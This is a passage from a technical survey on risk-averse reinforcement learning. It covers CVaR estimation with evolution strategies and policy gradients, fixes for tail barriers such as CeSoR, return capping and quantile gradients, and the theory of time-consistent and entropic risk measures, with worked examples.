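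The remedy is to run the winners again on fresh episodes and judge them only by the new results. If the 18 lucky candidates from the first population each run for another 500 episodes, each crashes five times on average, and their scores fall to about −120. The two rounds take 14,000 episodes, whereas running all 50 candidates for 500 episodes each would take 25,000.

Combining the old and new episodes would leave some of the luck in the estimate. A candidate with 100 clean episodes and five crashes in the next 500 scores −83 on the combined record. The old episodes can be useful for training, where later data gradually reduces the effect of luck, but not for reporting how safe the winner is. If the designer uses the second round to choose among the finalists, the chosen policy needs a third set of episodes, because that choice also favours lucky policies.

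A record without crashes also has to be long to be good evidence that crashes are rare. A policy that crashes in 1 per cent of episodes still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 in a row without a crash.

### Where policy gradients for CVaR get stuck

Gradient methods have the same shortage of tail episodes, and researchers have studied its consequences in more detail for them than for evolution strategies. The standard method, from Tamar and colleagues, weights each episode by how far its return falls below the batch's VaR, so at α = 0.05 it discards 95 per cent of episodes.

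*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) shows that the method can also stop learning altogether. Its example is a maze in which reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step deducts 1, up to a maximum of 32. The short route passes through a zone that is guarded in 20 per cent of episodes. The guard deducts a random amount, exponentially distributed with mean 32. The long route avoids the zone.

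Suppose the short route takes 8 steps and the long route takes 20. The worst 5 per cent of episodes on the short route are the quarter of guarded episodes with the highest charges, and their average charge is 32(1 + log 4), or about 76.

| Behaviour | Mean return | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the short route | 1.6 | −68 |
| Take the long route | −4 | −4 |
| Never reach the goal | −32 | −32 |

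The long route has by far the best CVaR. But an untrained agent mostly wanders until its return is −32, and at this risk level wandering is better than taking the short route.

In Greenberg and colleagues' experiment, up to 90 per cent of the episodes in a batch had a return of exactly −32. The batch's VaR was then also −32, so every episode in the tail had a shortfall of zero and the gradient vanished. Greenberg and colleagues say a policy has a tail barrier when the worst share β of its outcomes all have the same return. If β is larger than α, a small change to the policy can't change its CVaR.

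The agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of those episodes was among the worst 5 per cent, so the method never learned from them, a problem called blindness to success.

More data doesn't help. The gradient is non-zero only if sampling error places the estimated VaR above the flat part of the tail, and larger batches make that error rarer. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

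$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2},$$

where N is the number of episodes per batch. With N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

### Which failures carry over to evolution

An evolution strategy has the same shortage of tail episodes, which causes the variance calculated above. Whether it also ignores successful episodes depends on how it scores candidates.

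The gradient method's good and bad episodes all come from one policy that randomises its actions, whereas a candidate in an evolution strategy can behave well in all of its episodes. Suppose half of the candidates always take the long route and half always wander. If the search averages each candidate's own worst episodes, the long-route candidates score −4 and the wandering ones −32, so the two groups are easy to distinguish.

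If the search pools the returns of all candidates, the barrier comes back. The worst 5 per cent of the pooled returns are all −32, so the pool's VaR is −32 and every weight in the update is zero. A search that adjusts a shared threshold has a similar problem. Half of all returns lie below the threshold, instead of the intended 5 per cent, so the threshold drops quickly. Once it reaches −32, every candidate gets the same score, and learning stops unless the policy has already improved enough.

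Scoring candidates separately only partly solves the problem. If every candidate wanders in more than 5 per cent of its own episodes and never pays a guard, they all have a CVaR of −32. The search then has no gradient to follow until a perturbation produces a candidate that reliably reaches the goal by the long route. Larger perturbations make this more likely, and so does removing random action choices from the policy, because those choices add failures to every candidate's record.

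The maze also shows a drawback of starting with the mean and tightening the risk level later, as the section on static CVaR suggested. Greenberg and colleagues tested this schedule by itself, lowering the level from 1 to 0.05 over the first 80 per cent of training. The agent encountered the long route but learned the short one, which has the better mean. An evolution strategy that starts with the mean could also learn the short route and then be unable to find the long one through small perturbations, because the two behaviours are too different.

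### Sampling hard conditions more often

Greenberg and colleagues solved the maze by combining that schedule with a change in which episodes the agent sees. Their method, CeSoR, needs a simulator in which the designer can control some of the conditions, such as how often a guard appears and how much it charges. The sampling part works like this:

1. Draw most conditions from an adjustable distribution, and the remaining 20 per cent from the original one.
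2. Run the episodes and find the conditions that led to the lowest returns.
3. Refit the adjustable distribution to those conditions. This is the cross-entropy method, used here to find hard conditions instead of good policies.
4. Weight each episode by its original probability divided by the probability with which it was drawn, so that the CVaR estimate still refers to the original conditions.

This method doesn't require a gradient, so an evolution strategy can use it too. In the crash example, suppose every crash comes from an icy floor, which occurs in 1 per cent of episodes. If the simulator produces ice in 20 per cent of episodes, each icy episode gets a weight of 0.05 and each other episode gets about 1.24. With 100 episodes, the standard deviation of the CVaR estimate falls from 219 to 44, the same reduction as running 25 times as many episodes. The chance that none of a candidate's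 episodes has ice falls from 37 per cent to about one in five billion.

In the maze, CeSoR learned the long route. Training with only the sampler still suffered from blindness to success, and training with only the schedule led to the short route. In a driving task at α = 0.01, a car had to follow an erratic leader that rarely braked hard. CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28 per cent compared with the other methods, while the standard CVaR gradient did worse on CVaR than ordinary training for the mean. In a server-allocation task, CeSoR kept five servers running and added more when demand peaked, whereas the standard CVaR gradient constantly kept eight running.

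The method depends on knowing which conditions to vary. If the dangerous condition isn't among those the designer can control, the sampler can't make it more common.

### Keeping the threshold out of the flat tail

*Return Capping*, by Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), keeps every episode but replaces its return R with min(R, C), where C is a cap. They prove that if C equals the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy, any policy that maximises the mean capped return is CVaR-optimal.

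The capped return min(R, z) equals $z - (z-R)_+$, so for a fixed threshold its mean ranks policies exactly as the single-episode CVaR score does. For evolution strategies, only the rule for adjusting the cap is new. The cap follows a running average of the batch's VaR but can't fall below a fixed minimum. A search with a shared threshold could use the same rule to keep the threshold above −32 in the maze.

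Any policy's CVaR is a valid minimum, because it can't exceed the best CVaR, which can't exceed the best policy's VaR. Mead and colleagues usually set the minimum slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

In the harder version of the maze, an agent that wanders keeps losing points for up to 161 steps. All six runs with return capping learned the long route, while none of the six runs with the standard CVaR gradient reached the goal. Of six runs with a version of PPO trained on the worst episodes, two learned the long route, one learned the short route and three never reached the goal.

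The theoretically correct cap worked badly in the maze, but a much lower one worked well. The illustration with 8 and 20 steps suggests why. With a cap of −4, the average shortfall is 28 for wandering, 4.4 for the short route and 0 for the long route. Switching from wandering to the short route removes 84 per cent of the shortfall, which pushes the search strongly towards the wrong route. With a cap of −30, the shortfalls are 2, 1.95 and 0, so the same switch removes almost none of the shortfall and the search is only weakly pushed that way.

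No single rule for setting the minimum worked everywhere. In a modified Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, a low minimum didn't reliably lead to the best policy. Mead and colleagues had to set the minimum to the CVaR of a policy trained for the mean, and training that policy took 400,000 extra steps.

### Getting more out of the other episodes

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR at level α is the average of VaR, a quantile of the return, over all levels from 0 to α. They estimate the gradient partly from the worst episodes and partly from these quantiles. VaR can be split across time steps in a way that CVaR can't, so a learned function can estimate the quantiles from every step of every episode.

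They tested this with only 20 episodes per update, of which the standard method uses two at α = 0.1. In a maze similar to the one above, the standard method failed, return capping found the cautious route in only some of ten runs, and the new method found it quickly and kept to it. In versions of Lunar Lander and a pole-balancing task, the new method also achieved a high mean return and, among the methods that did so, avoided the risky area most consistently. Luo and Delage have not proved that their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

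This remedy doesn't help return-only search. Its gain comes from using the states and rewards within each episode, and averaging the quantiles of whole returns just gives the usual CVaR estimate.

Extreme-value estimates do transfer, because they need only returns. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, fit a curve to the moderately bad outcomes and extend it into the extreme tail. In terms of returns, the method picks a threshold u, takes the shortfalls u − R of all returns below it and fits a generalised Pareto distribution, which approximates the far tail of many common distributions. This distribution has a scale b and a shape ξ, where a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If a share p of returns lies below u, then

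$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u - \frac{b}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{(p/\alpha)^\xi - 1}{\xi}\right],$$

and for ξ = 0 this becomes $u - b\,[1 + \log(p/\alpha)]$.

For example, suppose that 50 of 500 returns lie below u, their average shortfall is 4 and the fitted ξ is 0. The estimated CVaR at level 0.01 is then u − 4(1 + log 10), or about u − 13.2. This estimate is based on 50 episodes, compared with five for the ordinary estimate.

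Pérez Mendoza and Godin use the ordinary estimate when a statistical test rejects the fitted curve. In a hedging task, their policies behaved much like those trained with ordinary CVaR in normal markets and lost less in extreme ones. Davar and colleagues' 2025 version of the method estimated the gradient by changing one policy parameter at a time, which is impractical for a neural network. The 2026 version differentiates through the simulated losses. An evolution strategy needs neither procedure because it can use the fitted CVaR as the fitness.

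Another option is to use only the mean and standard deviation, which depend on every episode. Tangri and Calliess (2026) do this for limits on VaR in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, because they find that ordinary CVaR estimates become unstable when the permitted probability of a violation is small. Cantelli's inequality gives the worst tail possible for a given mean and standard deviation. The matching lower bound on CVaR is the mean minus $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ standard deviations. In the crash example, this bound is −388, much lower than the true CVaR of −120, so a search using this bound would reject some acceptable policies.

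Neither method solves the problem of lucky candidates. If a candidate never crashes in its 100 episodes, every return is 100, the sample standard deviation is zero, and the bound from Cantelli's inequality is 100. A fitted tail can't predict −1,000 from those returns either. Extrapolation works when severe losses are larger versions of moderate ones, as they often are in finance. For crashes that ordinary episodes give no sign of, the search needs more episodes or harder conditions.

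### Experiments that evolved for the tail

*CVaR-RMD*, by Cui and Niu (2026), provides the best evidence on how many evaluations a tail score needs. It evolves programs that serve as heuristics for packing bins, routing vehicles and scheduling jobs. GPT-4o, a language model, rewrites promising programs, and the search keeps the best 24 of the 40 programs in each generation. Each program's score is its mean loss over the worst tenth of test conditions, so lower is better.

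Every program in a generation faces the same 64 conditions, so none can win by drawing easier ones, although a whole generation can still miss a rare condition. The search also adds each program's new results to its old ones and requires at least 512 evaluations before a program can enter the archive of best programs. Together, these raise the number of tail outcomes from about 6 to about 51.

The next table gives averages over the three tasks and 15 runs. All the versions ran on the same budget.

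| How the search ranks programs | Mean loss | CVaR of the loss | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, with accumulated results | 6.45 | 9.50 | 1.4% |
| Mean, with accumulated results | 6.47 | 10.06 | 2.3% |
| CVaR, latest 64 results only | 6.53 | 10.22 | 2.7% |

Ranking by a CVaR estimate from 64 results produced a worse tail than ranking by the mean. Using a noisy tail estimate can therefore be worse than using the mean, even when the designer cares about the tail. Once results accumulated, changing the number of conditions per generation had a smaller effect. The CVaR was 9.91 with 32 conditions and 9.42 with 128.

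Cui and Niu also compared other ways of emphasising bad outcomes. Presenting hard conditions more often gave a CVaR of 9.66, ranking by the single worst result gave 9.62, and ranking by VaR gave 9.71. Ranking by the worst result had the lowest failure rate, 1.3 per cent, but also the highest mean loss. CVaR kept its advantage over the mean on larger problems and on public benchmarks, where it lowered the tail loss by 6 to 9 per cent. Even the largest reported losses are below the penalty of 25 for a failure, so they appear to exclude failed runs and need to be read alongside the failure rates.

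In *MORSE*, Kotecha and del Rio Chanona (2025) used a genetic algorithm to evolve neural-network policies that decide how much stock to order and how to transport it. The algorithm looks for good compromises between profit, emissions and delivery time. In the risk-averse version, each policy runs for 500 episodes, and its score on each objective is the CVaR over those episodes.

To check the result, they picked one policy at random from the risk-averse set and compared it with one from a set evolved for the mean, running each 1,000 times. The risk-averse policy had the better CVaR on all three objectives. This is encouraging, but each set contains many different compromises, and the test covered only one policy from each. The networks had no input for the profit earned so far, which a policy that maximises static CVaR may need. MORSE did better than two other learning methods in a separate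 benchmark, which did not focus on tail risk.

*Adaptive Risk Sensitive Model Predictive Control with Stochastic Search* (Wang, So and colleagues, 2020) introduces RS3 and compares it with SDPG, a gradient method that learns the whole distribution of returns. RS3 samples many sequences of control actions and runs each one through many noisy simulations. It then scores each sequence by its CVaR at level 0.1 and moves towards those that score well. The two methods were tested on swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The table gives the CVaR of the cost, so lower is better.

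| Task and noise level | RS3 | SDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 0.3 | 170.7 | 172.9 |
| Pendulum, 3.0 | 203.7 | 206.8 |
| Cart and pole, 0.3 | 292.3 | 302.8 |
| Cart and pole, 1.0 | 304.2 | 617.8 |
| Cart and pole, 2.0 | 326.9 | 659.6 |

The differences on the pendulum are under 2 per cent. On the cart, SDPG failed the task most of the time at the two higher noise levels, so those rows reflect more than its handling of the tail. RS3 also had the important advantage of recalculating its plan during the episode, while SDPG's policy is fixed after training. Wang and colleagues attribute RS3's better results to this replanning. The experiment shows that black-box search can optimise CVaR, but not that it does so better than a gradient method.

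Direct comparisons are rare. A fair one would train the same network with both approaches and count every episode, including those used for re-testing. The guarded maze would be a good place to start, because results for return capping and quantile gradients already exist there and the long, cautious route is easy to recognise. If the reasoning above is right, an evolution strategy that scores each candidate separately will find that route more often than one that pools returns.

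## Why returns alone cannot reveal nested risk, and the one exception

Running more episodes makes an estimate of static CVaR more accurate, but it doesn't help a return-only search optimise nested CVaR, because policies with the same distribution of returns can have different nested values. The entropic risk measures are the only time-consistent family that a return-only search can optimise.

### Two processes with the same returns

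Take α = 0.5 and two policies, each of which leads to a two-step process that pays only at the end.

- Process E (for early) settles everything at the first step. The return is 0 with probability 1/4 and 10 otherwise.
- Process L (for late) tosses a fair coin at each step. The return is 0 if both coins fail and 10 otherwise.

Both processes return 0 a quarter of the time. The worse half of the returns is an even mix of 0s and 10s, so static CVaR is 5 for both.

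Nested CVaR works backwards from the last step. In E, nothing is uncertain after the first step, so only the calculation at the start matters, and it gives 5. In L, a failed first coin leaves an even chance of 0 or 10, and the worse half is 0. One step earlier, the first coin leads to a value of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the worse half is again 0.

| Process | Returns | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
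|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 (¼), 10 (¾) | 5 | 5 |
| L | 0 (¼), 10 (¾) | 5 | 0 |
| L with 1 added to every return | 1 (¼), 11 (¾) | 6 | 1 |

The last row shows that no statistic of the return distribution can even rank policies as nested CVaR does, if the statistic never falls when every outcome rises. Any such statistic gives E and L the same value, so it ranks the improved L at least as high as E. Nested CVaR ranks the improved L lower, at 1 compared with 5 for E.

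The gap can be much larger. If L tossed ten coins and returned 0 only when all ten failed, its static CVaR would be 9.98 and its nested CVaR would still be 0.

More episodes can't help a search distinguish E from L, because the returns from both are independent draws from the same distribution. Anything the search computes from the same number of returns therefore has the same distribution for both processes. Recording every reward wouldn't help here either, since neither process gives any reward before the end, so the search would have to observe the result of the first coin flip.

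A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of the return. A search that observes only returns can identify only law-invariant measures. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) makes the same point about statistics in general, that observations of a random quantity can reveal only its distribution.

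Returns still bound the nested value. Over T steps, nested CVaR lies between static CVaR at level $\alpha^T$ and the mean. For E and L, these bounds are 0 and 7.5. A search could maximise the lower bound instead of the nested value, but in a long task that bound depends on a tiny share of episodes, so it is hard to estimate and usually far too pessimistic.

The nested CVaR of a gamble depends on how its uncertainty is divided between steps. Beiglböck and colleagues compare a single gamble that resolves at the first step with the same gamble resolving at the second. With the same α at both steps, nested CVaR is equal for the two, because the other step involves no uncertainty. Delay alone therefore doesn't lower the value, and dividing the uncertainty can also raise it. Suppose the first step reveals half of the failures, so that it leads to a certain 0 with probability 1/8, and the second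 step reveals the rest. The returns are the same as before, but nested CVaR is 5.4, higher than for E.

### The entropic risk measure

Static CVaR is law-invariant but not time-consistent, and nested CVaR is time-consistent but not law-invariant. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, asked which dynamic risk measures are both. For bounded returns, their conditions are:

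1. A certain return of zero has value zero, and adding a known amount to the return adds that amount to the value.
2. Raising outcomes never lowers the value.
3. Every possible loss counts. If a contract pays nothing except for a fixed loss on some event, and the event has positive probability, the contract has a negative value.
4. The value at the start depends only on the distribution of the return.
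5. Replacing the return by its value at a later time doesn't change its value at the start.

The only measures that meet all five have the form

$$V_t = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log E_t[\exp(-\beta R)],$$

where $E_t$ is the expectation given what is known at time t, and β is the same at every step. This is the entropic risk measure. It is the certain amount that an agent with the utility function $-\exp(-\beta R)$ would accept in place of the return. A positive β makes the agent risk-averse. The limit at β = 0 is the mean, and the limit at β = ∞ is the worst possible return. Negative values of β also meet the conditions and favour risk, as in the objective for language models that try a problem many times.

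It takes only a few lines to check that static and nested values agree. By definition, $\exp(-\beta V_{t+1}) = E_{t+1}[\exp(-\beta R)]$. Now take the expectation at time t on both sides. The tower property says that the average of tomorrow's conditional averages is today's average, so

$$E_t[\exp(-\beta V_{t+1})] = E_t\big[E_{t+1}[\exp(-\beta R)]\big] = E_t[\exp(-\beta R)] = \exp(-\beta V_t).$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by −β gives

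$$V_t = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log E_t[\exp(-\beta V_{t+1})],$$

which is the nested calculation, with the entropic measure applied to the next step's value.

With β = 0.2, the entropic measure gives process E a value of $-5\log(\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 e^{-2})$, or 5.23. In process L, the value is 2.83 if the first coin fails and 10 if it succeeds. Applying the entropic measure to those two values gives 5.23 again.

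The theorem assumes that fresh, continuous randomness arrives at every step, so that any distribution can arise at any point. In a task with less randomness, other measures can happen to be time-consistent. For example, static CVaR is time-consistent in any task whose outcome is decided in a single step.

### Why no other measure qualifies

Kupper and Schachermayer proved the result for an infinite sequence of steps, using random walks. Beiglböck and colleagues give a shorter proof that needs only two steps, restated below in terms of returns.

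A gamble at the second step that is independent of the first step must have the same value after the first step, whatever has happened. Suppose instead that it was worth at least b after some events and at most a, which is less than b, after others. We can choose one event of each kind, with equal probabilities, and define a contract for each that pays the gamble minus b if its event occurs and nothing otherwise. The two contracts have the same return distribution, so they must have the same value at the start. But by the fifth condition we can replace the gamble by its value after the first step. The first contract is then worth at least zero, while the second has a negative value because it can produce a loss and never a gain, which contradicts their having the same value.

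Next, suppose the first step chooses at random which of several gambles the second step will run. We can replace each gamble by its value without changing the value of the whole. By law invariance, the same must hold for a lottery with the same distribution that resolves all at once, so we can replace part of any lottery by that part's value. CVaR lacks this property. The return distribution shared by E and L has a CVaR of 5, but if we replace the even chance of 0 or 10 by its CVaR of 0, the CVaR of the whole lottery drops to 0.

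By a theorem of Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti, if a measure allows this replacement, varies continuously with the probabilities and always lies strictly between the best and worst outcomes, it must equal $u^{-1}(E[u(R)])$ for some continuous, strictly monotone function u. The proof shows that the other conditions supply the continuity, and that the only measures that don't lie strictly between the extremes are the worst case, which the theorem includes, and the best case, which the third condition rules out.

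Finally, adding m to every outcome must add m to the value. So for every m, $u(x+m)$ must be a rescaled and shifted copy of $u(x)$. The only such functions are straight lines, which give the mean, and exponentials, which give the entropic measure.

Longer tasks offer no way out, because one can group their steps into two stages and apply the same argument.

### Relaxing a condition

The first condition is the easiest to give up. Kupper and Schachermayer show that without it, under some continuity conditions, the measure can be $u^{-1}(E[u(R)])$ for any continuous, strictly increasing u. An evolution strategy can then use u(R) as the fitness of a single episode, but the policy generally needs the running return as an input, because the reward collected so far changes how much risk it should accept in the next gamble.

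Another option is to require a weaker form of time consistency. *Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2009) reviews several, including the requirement that a position is acceptable today if it will be acceptable tomorrow in every scenario. Static CVaR violates even this requirement. In the earlier two-branch example, the gamble was worth −8 or −10 after the first step but −13.6 at the start, so someone who accepts anything worth at least −10 would reject it today but accept it tomorrow in either branch.

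Kupper and Schachermayer cite Weber's theorem that a law-invariant, convex measure satisfying this requirement and its counterpart for rejected positions must be a shortfall risk measure. For returns, this measure is the largest m for which $E[u(R-m)]$ is at least zero, where u is an increasing, concave function with u(0) = 0. If u counts each point below m three times as heavily as each point above it, E and L are both worth 5. The weaker consistency follows from the tower property, since an expectation that is non-negative after every possible first step is also non-negative at the start. A search can calculate this measure from returns, so it suits a designer who only wants to avoid reversals like the one above.

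Beiglböck and colleagues instead weaken law invariance. Under their "adapted" version, the value can depend on both the distribution of the return and how information about it arrives. For a two-step process, this means it can depend on the distribution over the return distributions that may remain after the first step. In E, the first step settles the return, at 0 with probability 1/4 or at 10 with probability 3/4. In L, the first step leads half the time to a certain 10 and half the time to an even chance of 0 or 10. E and L therefore have different distributions over distributions, although their returns have the same overall distribution.

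With this weaker condition, the time-consistent measures are no longer limited to the entropic family. Given the third condition and a technical continuity condition, they are exactly the measures that apply some law-invariant risk measure at each step to the next step's value. This risk measure may differ from step to step. Nested CVaR is one example. If all amounts are in discounted units and the first condition holds at every step, the result still doesn't depend on payment dates, only on the total and when information about it arrives.

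Beiglböck and colleagues regard ordinary law invariance as a very strong requirement for a process that unfolds over time. That is a good reason to prefer the adapted version when a designer can choose any risk measure. The adapted version isn't an option for a search that uses only returns, because returns don't show when the information arrived.

### Exponential fitness

To optimise the entropic measure, the search scores each episode by

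$$F = -\exp(-\beta R).$$

The entropic value rises whenever the mean of this score rises, so the two have the same best policy. One episode per candidate gives an unbiased estimate of the mean score, with no threshold to search for and no returns to sort. To keep the size of the updates comparable with those for the mean return, the search can scale the exponentials so that they average 1:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-\beta R_i)}{\frac1n\sum_j \exp(-\beta R_j)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{\beta n\sigma}\sum_i w_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

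For returns of 2, 6, 9 and 4 and β = 0.2, the weights are 1.69, 0.76, 0.42 and 1.13, so the search moves away from the worst episode's perturbation about four times as strongly as from the best one's. Dividing by an average from the same batch adds a small bias, which shrinks as the population grows. Subtracting the same constant from every return doesn't change these weights, and it prevents overflow when returns are very negative.

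With one episode per candidate, rank shaping removes the effect of β from this fitness. The score always rises with the return, so for every β the candidates have the same ranks as under raw returns. Z-scores keep the effect of β, but a single episode with a very low return still inflates the standard deviation.

The policy doesn't need the running return as an input. If y is the reward so far and G is the rest, then $\exp(-\beta(y+G))$ is $\exp(-\beta y)$ times $\exp(-\beta G)$. The first factor is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action is best. Cherrat and colleagues use this to leave accumulated profit out of their entropic calculation for hedging, but they need it for static CVaR.

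In the task with two rewards, the entropic policy therefore makes the same choice whether the first reward is 0 or 10. It gambles in both cases if β is below about 0.041 and plays safe in both cases if β is higher. It never follows the plan with the best static CVaR, which gambles only after a 0.

The entropic measure also avoids two difficulties that CVaR had with time. Kupper and Schachermayer point out that its value for a sum of independent gambles is the sum of their values. If independent, normally distributed noise with total variance $\sigma^2$ affects the return, the penalty is $\beta\sigma^2/2$ however many steps the noise is spread over. Doubling a robot's control frequency therefore doesn't change the penalty, whereas it raised the nested CVaR penalty by 41 per cent. If deliveries are independent, each has the same penalty whether an episode is one delivery or a whole shift.

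### When the variance explodes

The exponential gives very bad episodes enormous weight, which makes the score noisy. Cherrat and colleagues show that for normally distributed returns with standard deviation σ, the average squared weight is $e^{\beta^2\sigma^2}$. It follows that estimating the entropic value takes about

$$\frac{e^{\beta^2\sigma^2}-1}{\beta^2\sigma^2}$$

times as many episodes as estimating the mean equally well.

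To compare the entropic value with CVaR, we choose β so that the two are about equally cautious. For normal returns, a small increase in the standard deviation σ lowers the entropic value by βσ times that increase. It lowers CVaR by a fixed multiple of the increase, 1.75 at α = 0.1. In the table, we set βσ equal to that multiple.

| CVaR level α | Matching βσ | Episodes for CVaR (mean = 1) | Episodes for entropic value (mean = 1) |
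|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 21 | 171 |

The entropic measure is affordable for moderate caution and very expensive for extreme caution.

With heavier tails, the entropic measure can fail altogether. In Greenberg and colleagues' guarded maze, with routes of 8 and 20 steps and an exponentially distributed charge with mean 32, the long route has the higher entropic value once β exceeds about 0.0162. But the single-episode score on the short route has infinite variance once β reaches 1/64 (about 0.0156), so estimates for this risky route are extremely unreliable whenever β is large enough to favour the safe one. At β = 1/32 and above, the short route's entropic value is minus infinity. Cherrat and colleagues find the same in finance, where a trader who has sold a call option and holds too few shares can have an entropic value of minus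 infinity under standard price models.

This doesn't show up in a finite sample, because its average is always finite. The estimate is also optimistic, since the logarithm of the average exponential over a finite number of episodes overstates the entropic value on average. This bias affects reported entropic values but not single-episode scores.

### Choosing β

A CVaR level of 0.1 always refers to the worst tenth of episodes. No value of β in the entropic measure corresponds to a fixed fraction of episodes, because the measure weights each episode by how low its return is rather than by its rank. For normal returns with βσ = 1.75, the worst tenth of episodes gets 68 per cent of the weight. For the crash-prone policy from the previous section (−1,000 in 1 per cent of episodes and 100 otherwise), the crashes get 99.8 per cent of the weight at β = 0.01. The right β also depends on the units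 of reward, so a designer who doubles every reward has to halve β to keep the same preferences.

An outcome that is D points worse than usual and has probability p contributes $p\,e^{\beta D}$ to the average exponential, while ordinary episodes contribute about 1. The bad outcome begins to dominate the average when βD exceeds log(1/p). For the crash, D is 1,100 and p is 0.01, so this happens at β = 0.0042. The policy's value drops abruptly, from 23 at β = 0.003 to −540 at β = 0.01.

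Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, suggest choosing β from the returns of a policy trained for the mean. The designer estimates the mean μ and variance $\sigma^2$ of those returns and sets $\beta = \kappa|\mu|/\sigma^2$, with κ between 0 and 1. (The paper writes risk aversion as a negative β.) For small β, the entropic value is about $\mu - \beta\sigma^2/2$, so when μ is positive, κ = 1 gives a value of about $\mu/2$.

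For the crash-prone policy, κ = 1 gives β = 0.0074 and a predicted value of 44.5, but the true value is −384. Jonnalagadda and colleagues advise checking the next terms of the approximation, which would reveal the problem here because the skewness term is −119, much larger in magnitude than the variance term of −44.5. However, if a sample contains no crash, the estimated variance is zero and the rule gives no β.

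Their portfolio experiment adds little guidance. On market data from 2021 to 2023, all three risk-averse settings gained between 22 and 46 per cent, while the risk-neutral and risk-seeking ones lost between 50 and 90 per cent. But two of the profitable settings have a negative Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by its standard deviation), which is hard to reconcile with a profit. The method also used a risk critic instead of relying on returns alone.

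### Discounting breaks the agreement

So far, the return has been a plain sum of rewards. If it is discounted instead, as $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with γ below 1, every reward from step t onwards is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ or less. This shrinks the remaining gambles, which has the same effect, in the units of that step, as lowering the risk aversion β. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that the static entropic value satisfies an exact recursion only if the risk aversion at step t is $\beta\gamma^t$.

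With γ = 0.99, risk aversion halves every 69 steps. Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy repeatedly chooses between a certain 2 and a gamble with equal chances of 10 and −4. It takes the 2 through step 87 and gambles from step 88 onwards. This plan is time-consistent if everyone remembers the schedule, but an operator who recalculates at step 88 with the original β will choose the 2. The policy also needs to know the current step to follow the plan.

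Many algorithms instead keep β fixed at every step, because the best action then depends only on the state. That gives a different objective, which can't be computed from returns alone. Take γ = 0.9, β = 0.2 and a fair coin that decides whether the reward after two steps is 0 or 10. The discounted return is 0 or 8.1 with equal probability, no matter when the coin is tossed. With β fixed, the nested value is 2.43 if the coin is tossed at the first step and 2.29 if it is tossed at the second.

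For a risk-averse agent, the nested value with fixed β is never higher than the static one. Jonnalagadda and colleagues bound the difference by

$$\frac{\beta\gamma\,s^2}{8(1-\gamma^2)},$$

where s is the difference between the highest and lowest nested values of any state. At γ = 0.99 this is about $6.2\,\beta s^2$, which can be large, although it shrinks to zero as β does.

When episodes have a natural end, evolution strategies can avoid the problem because they don't need discounting to keep their estimates stable. With undiscounted returns, maximising the exponential score again optimises both the static and nested values. If the discount reflects a real preference for early rewards, the designer has to accept that risk aversion decreases over the episode.

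### The mean and the worst case

At the two ends of the family, β = 0 gives the mean and β = ∞ gives the lowest possible return, which are 7.5 and 0 for both E and L. Only these two measures in the family double in value when every return doubles. A designer who wants a time-consistent measure that works from returns and doesn't depend on the units of reward must therefore either ignore risk or consider only the worst outcome.

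The mean is the easiest objective for an evolution strategy, since the fitness is the return itself. The worst case is the hardest, even though it is law-invariant, because no number of episodes can rule out a lower return that hasn't occurred yet. The lowest return in a sample can overestimate the true worst case but never underestimate it.

The entropic value approaches the worst case slowly as β grows. If the worst return has probability p, the entropic value is about log(1/p)/β above it. For process E, the value is 1.4 at β = 1 and 0.14 at β = 10. For a failure with probability one in a million, the gap at β = 1 would be 13.8, and the search would need around a million episodes to sample the failure once. Someone who cares only about the worst case does better to look for bad conditions in the simulator than to wait for them to occur by chance.

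## Optimising dynamic risk with more information than the return

The nested CVaR of a policy depends on how much uncertainty each step resolves, and the return doesn't show this. An evolution strategy can still optimise nested CVaR, or a related measure, if it calculates the fitness from more than the return. It can do this in four main ways.

| Method | What it needs besides the return | Cost per candidate | What it optimises |
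|---|---|---|---|
| Nested simulation | Restarts from any intermediate state | 3.2 million paths for 20 branches over 5 steps | Nested CVaR |
| Risk critic | States, actions, rewards and next states | A share of the critic's training | Nested CVaR, as far as the critic is accurate |
| Average of one-step risks | The reward at every step | One episode | A different dynamic measure |
| Trained adversary | Control over the simulator's random events | One episode, plus the adversary's training | A nested measure, if the adversary is good enough |

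All four methods treat the policy as a black box, because the search never differentiates it, but they need different amounts of access to the simulator. The papers on these methods use gradients or Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state, so the evolutionary versions are supported by derivations, not experiments.

### Branching from intermediate states

Nested simulation needs a simulator that the search can save and restart in the middle of an episode. The fitness then follows directly from the definition of nested CVaR:

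1. From the start state, run the candidate for one step m times, with fresh random events each time.
2. From each state it reaches, run the next step m times, and continue until the episode ends.
3. Work backwards. At each state, add each branch's reward to the value of the state it leads to, and average the lowest αm of these sums.

The fitness is the value at the start. With enough branches, it distinguishes processes E and L, which have the same returns but nested values of 5 and 0 at α = 0.5.

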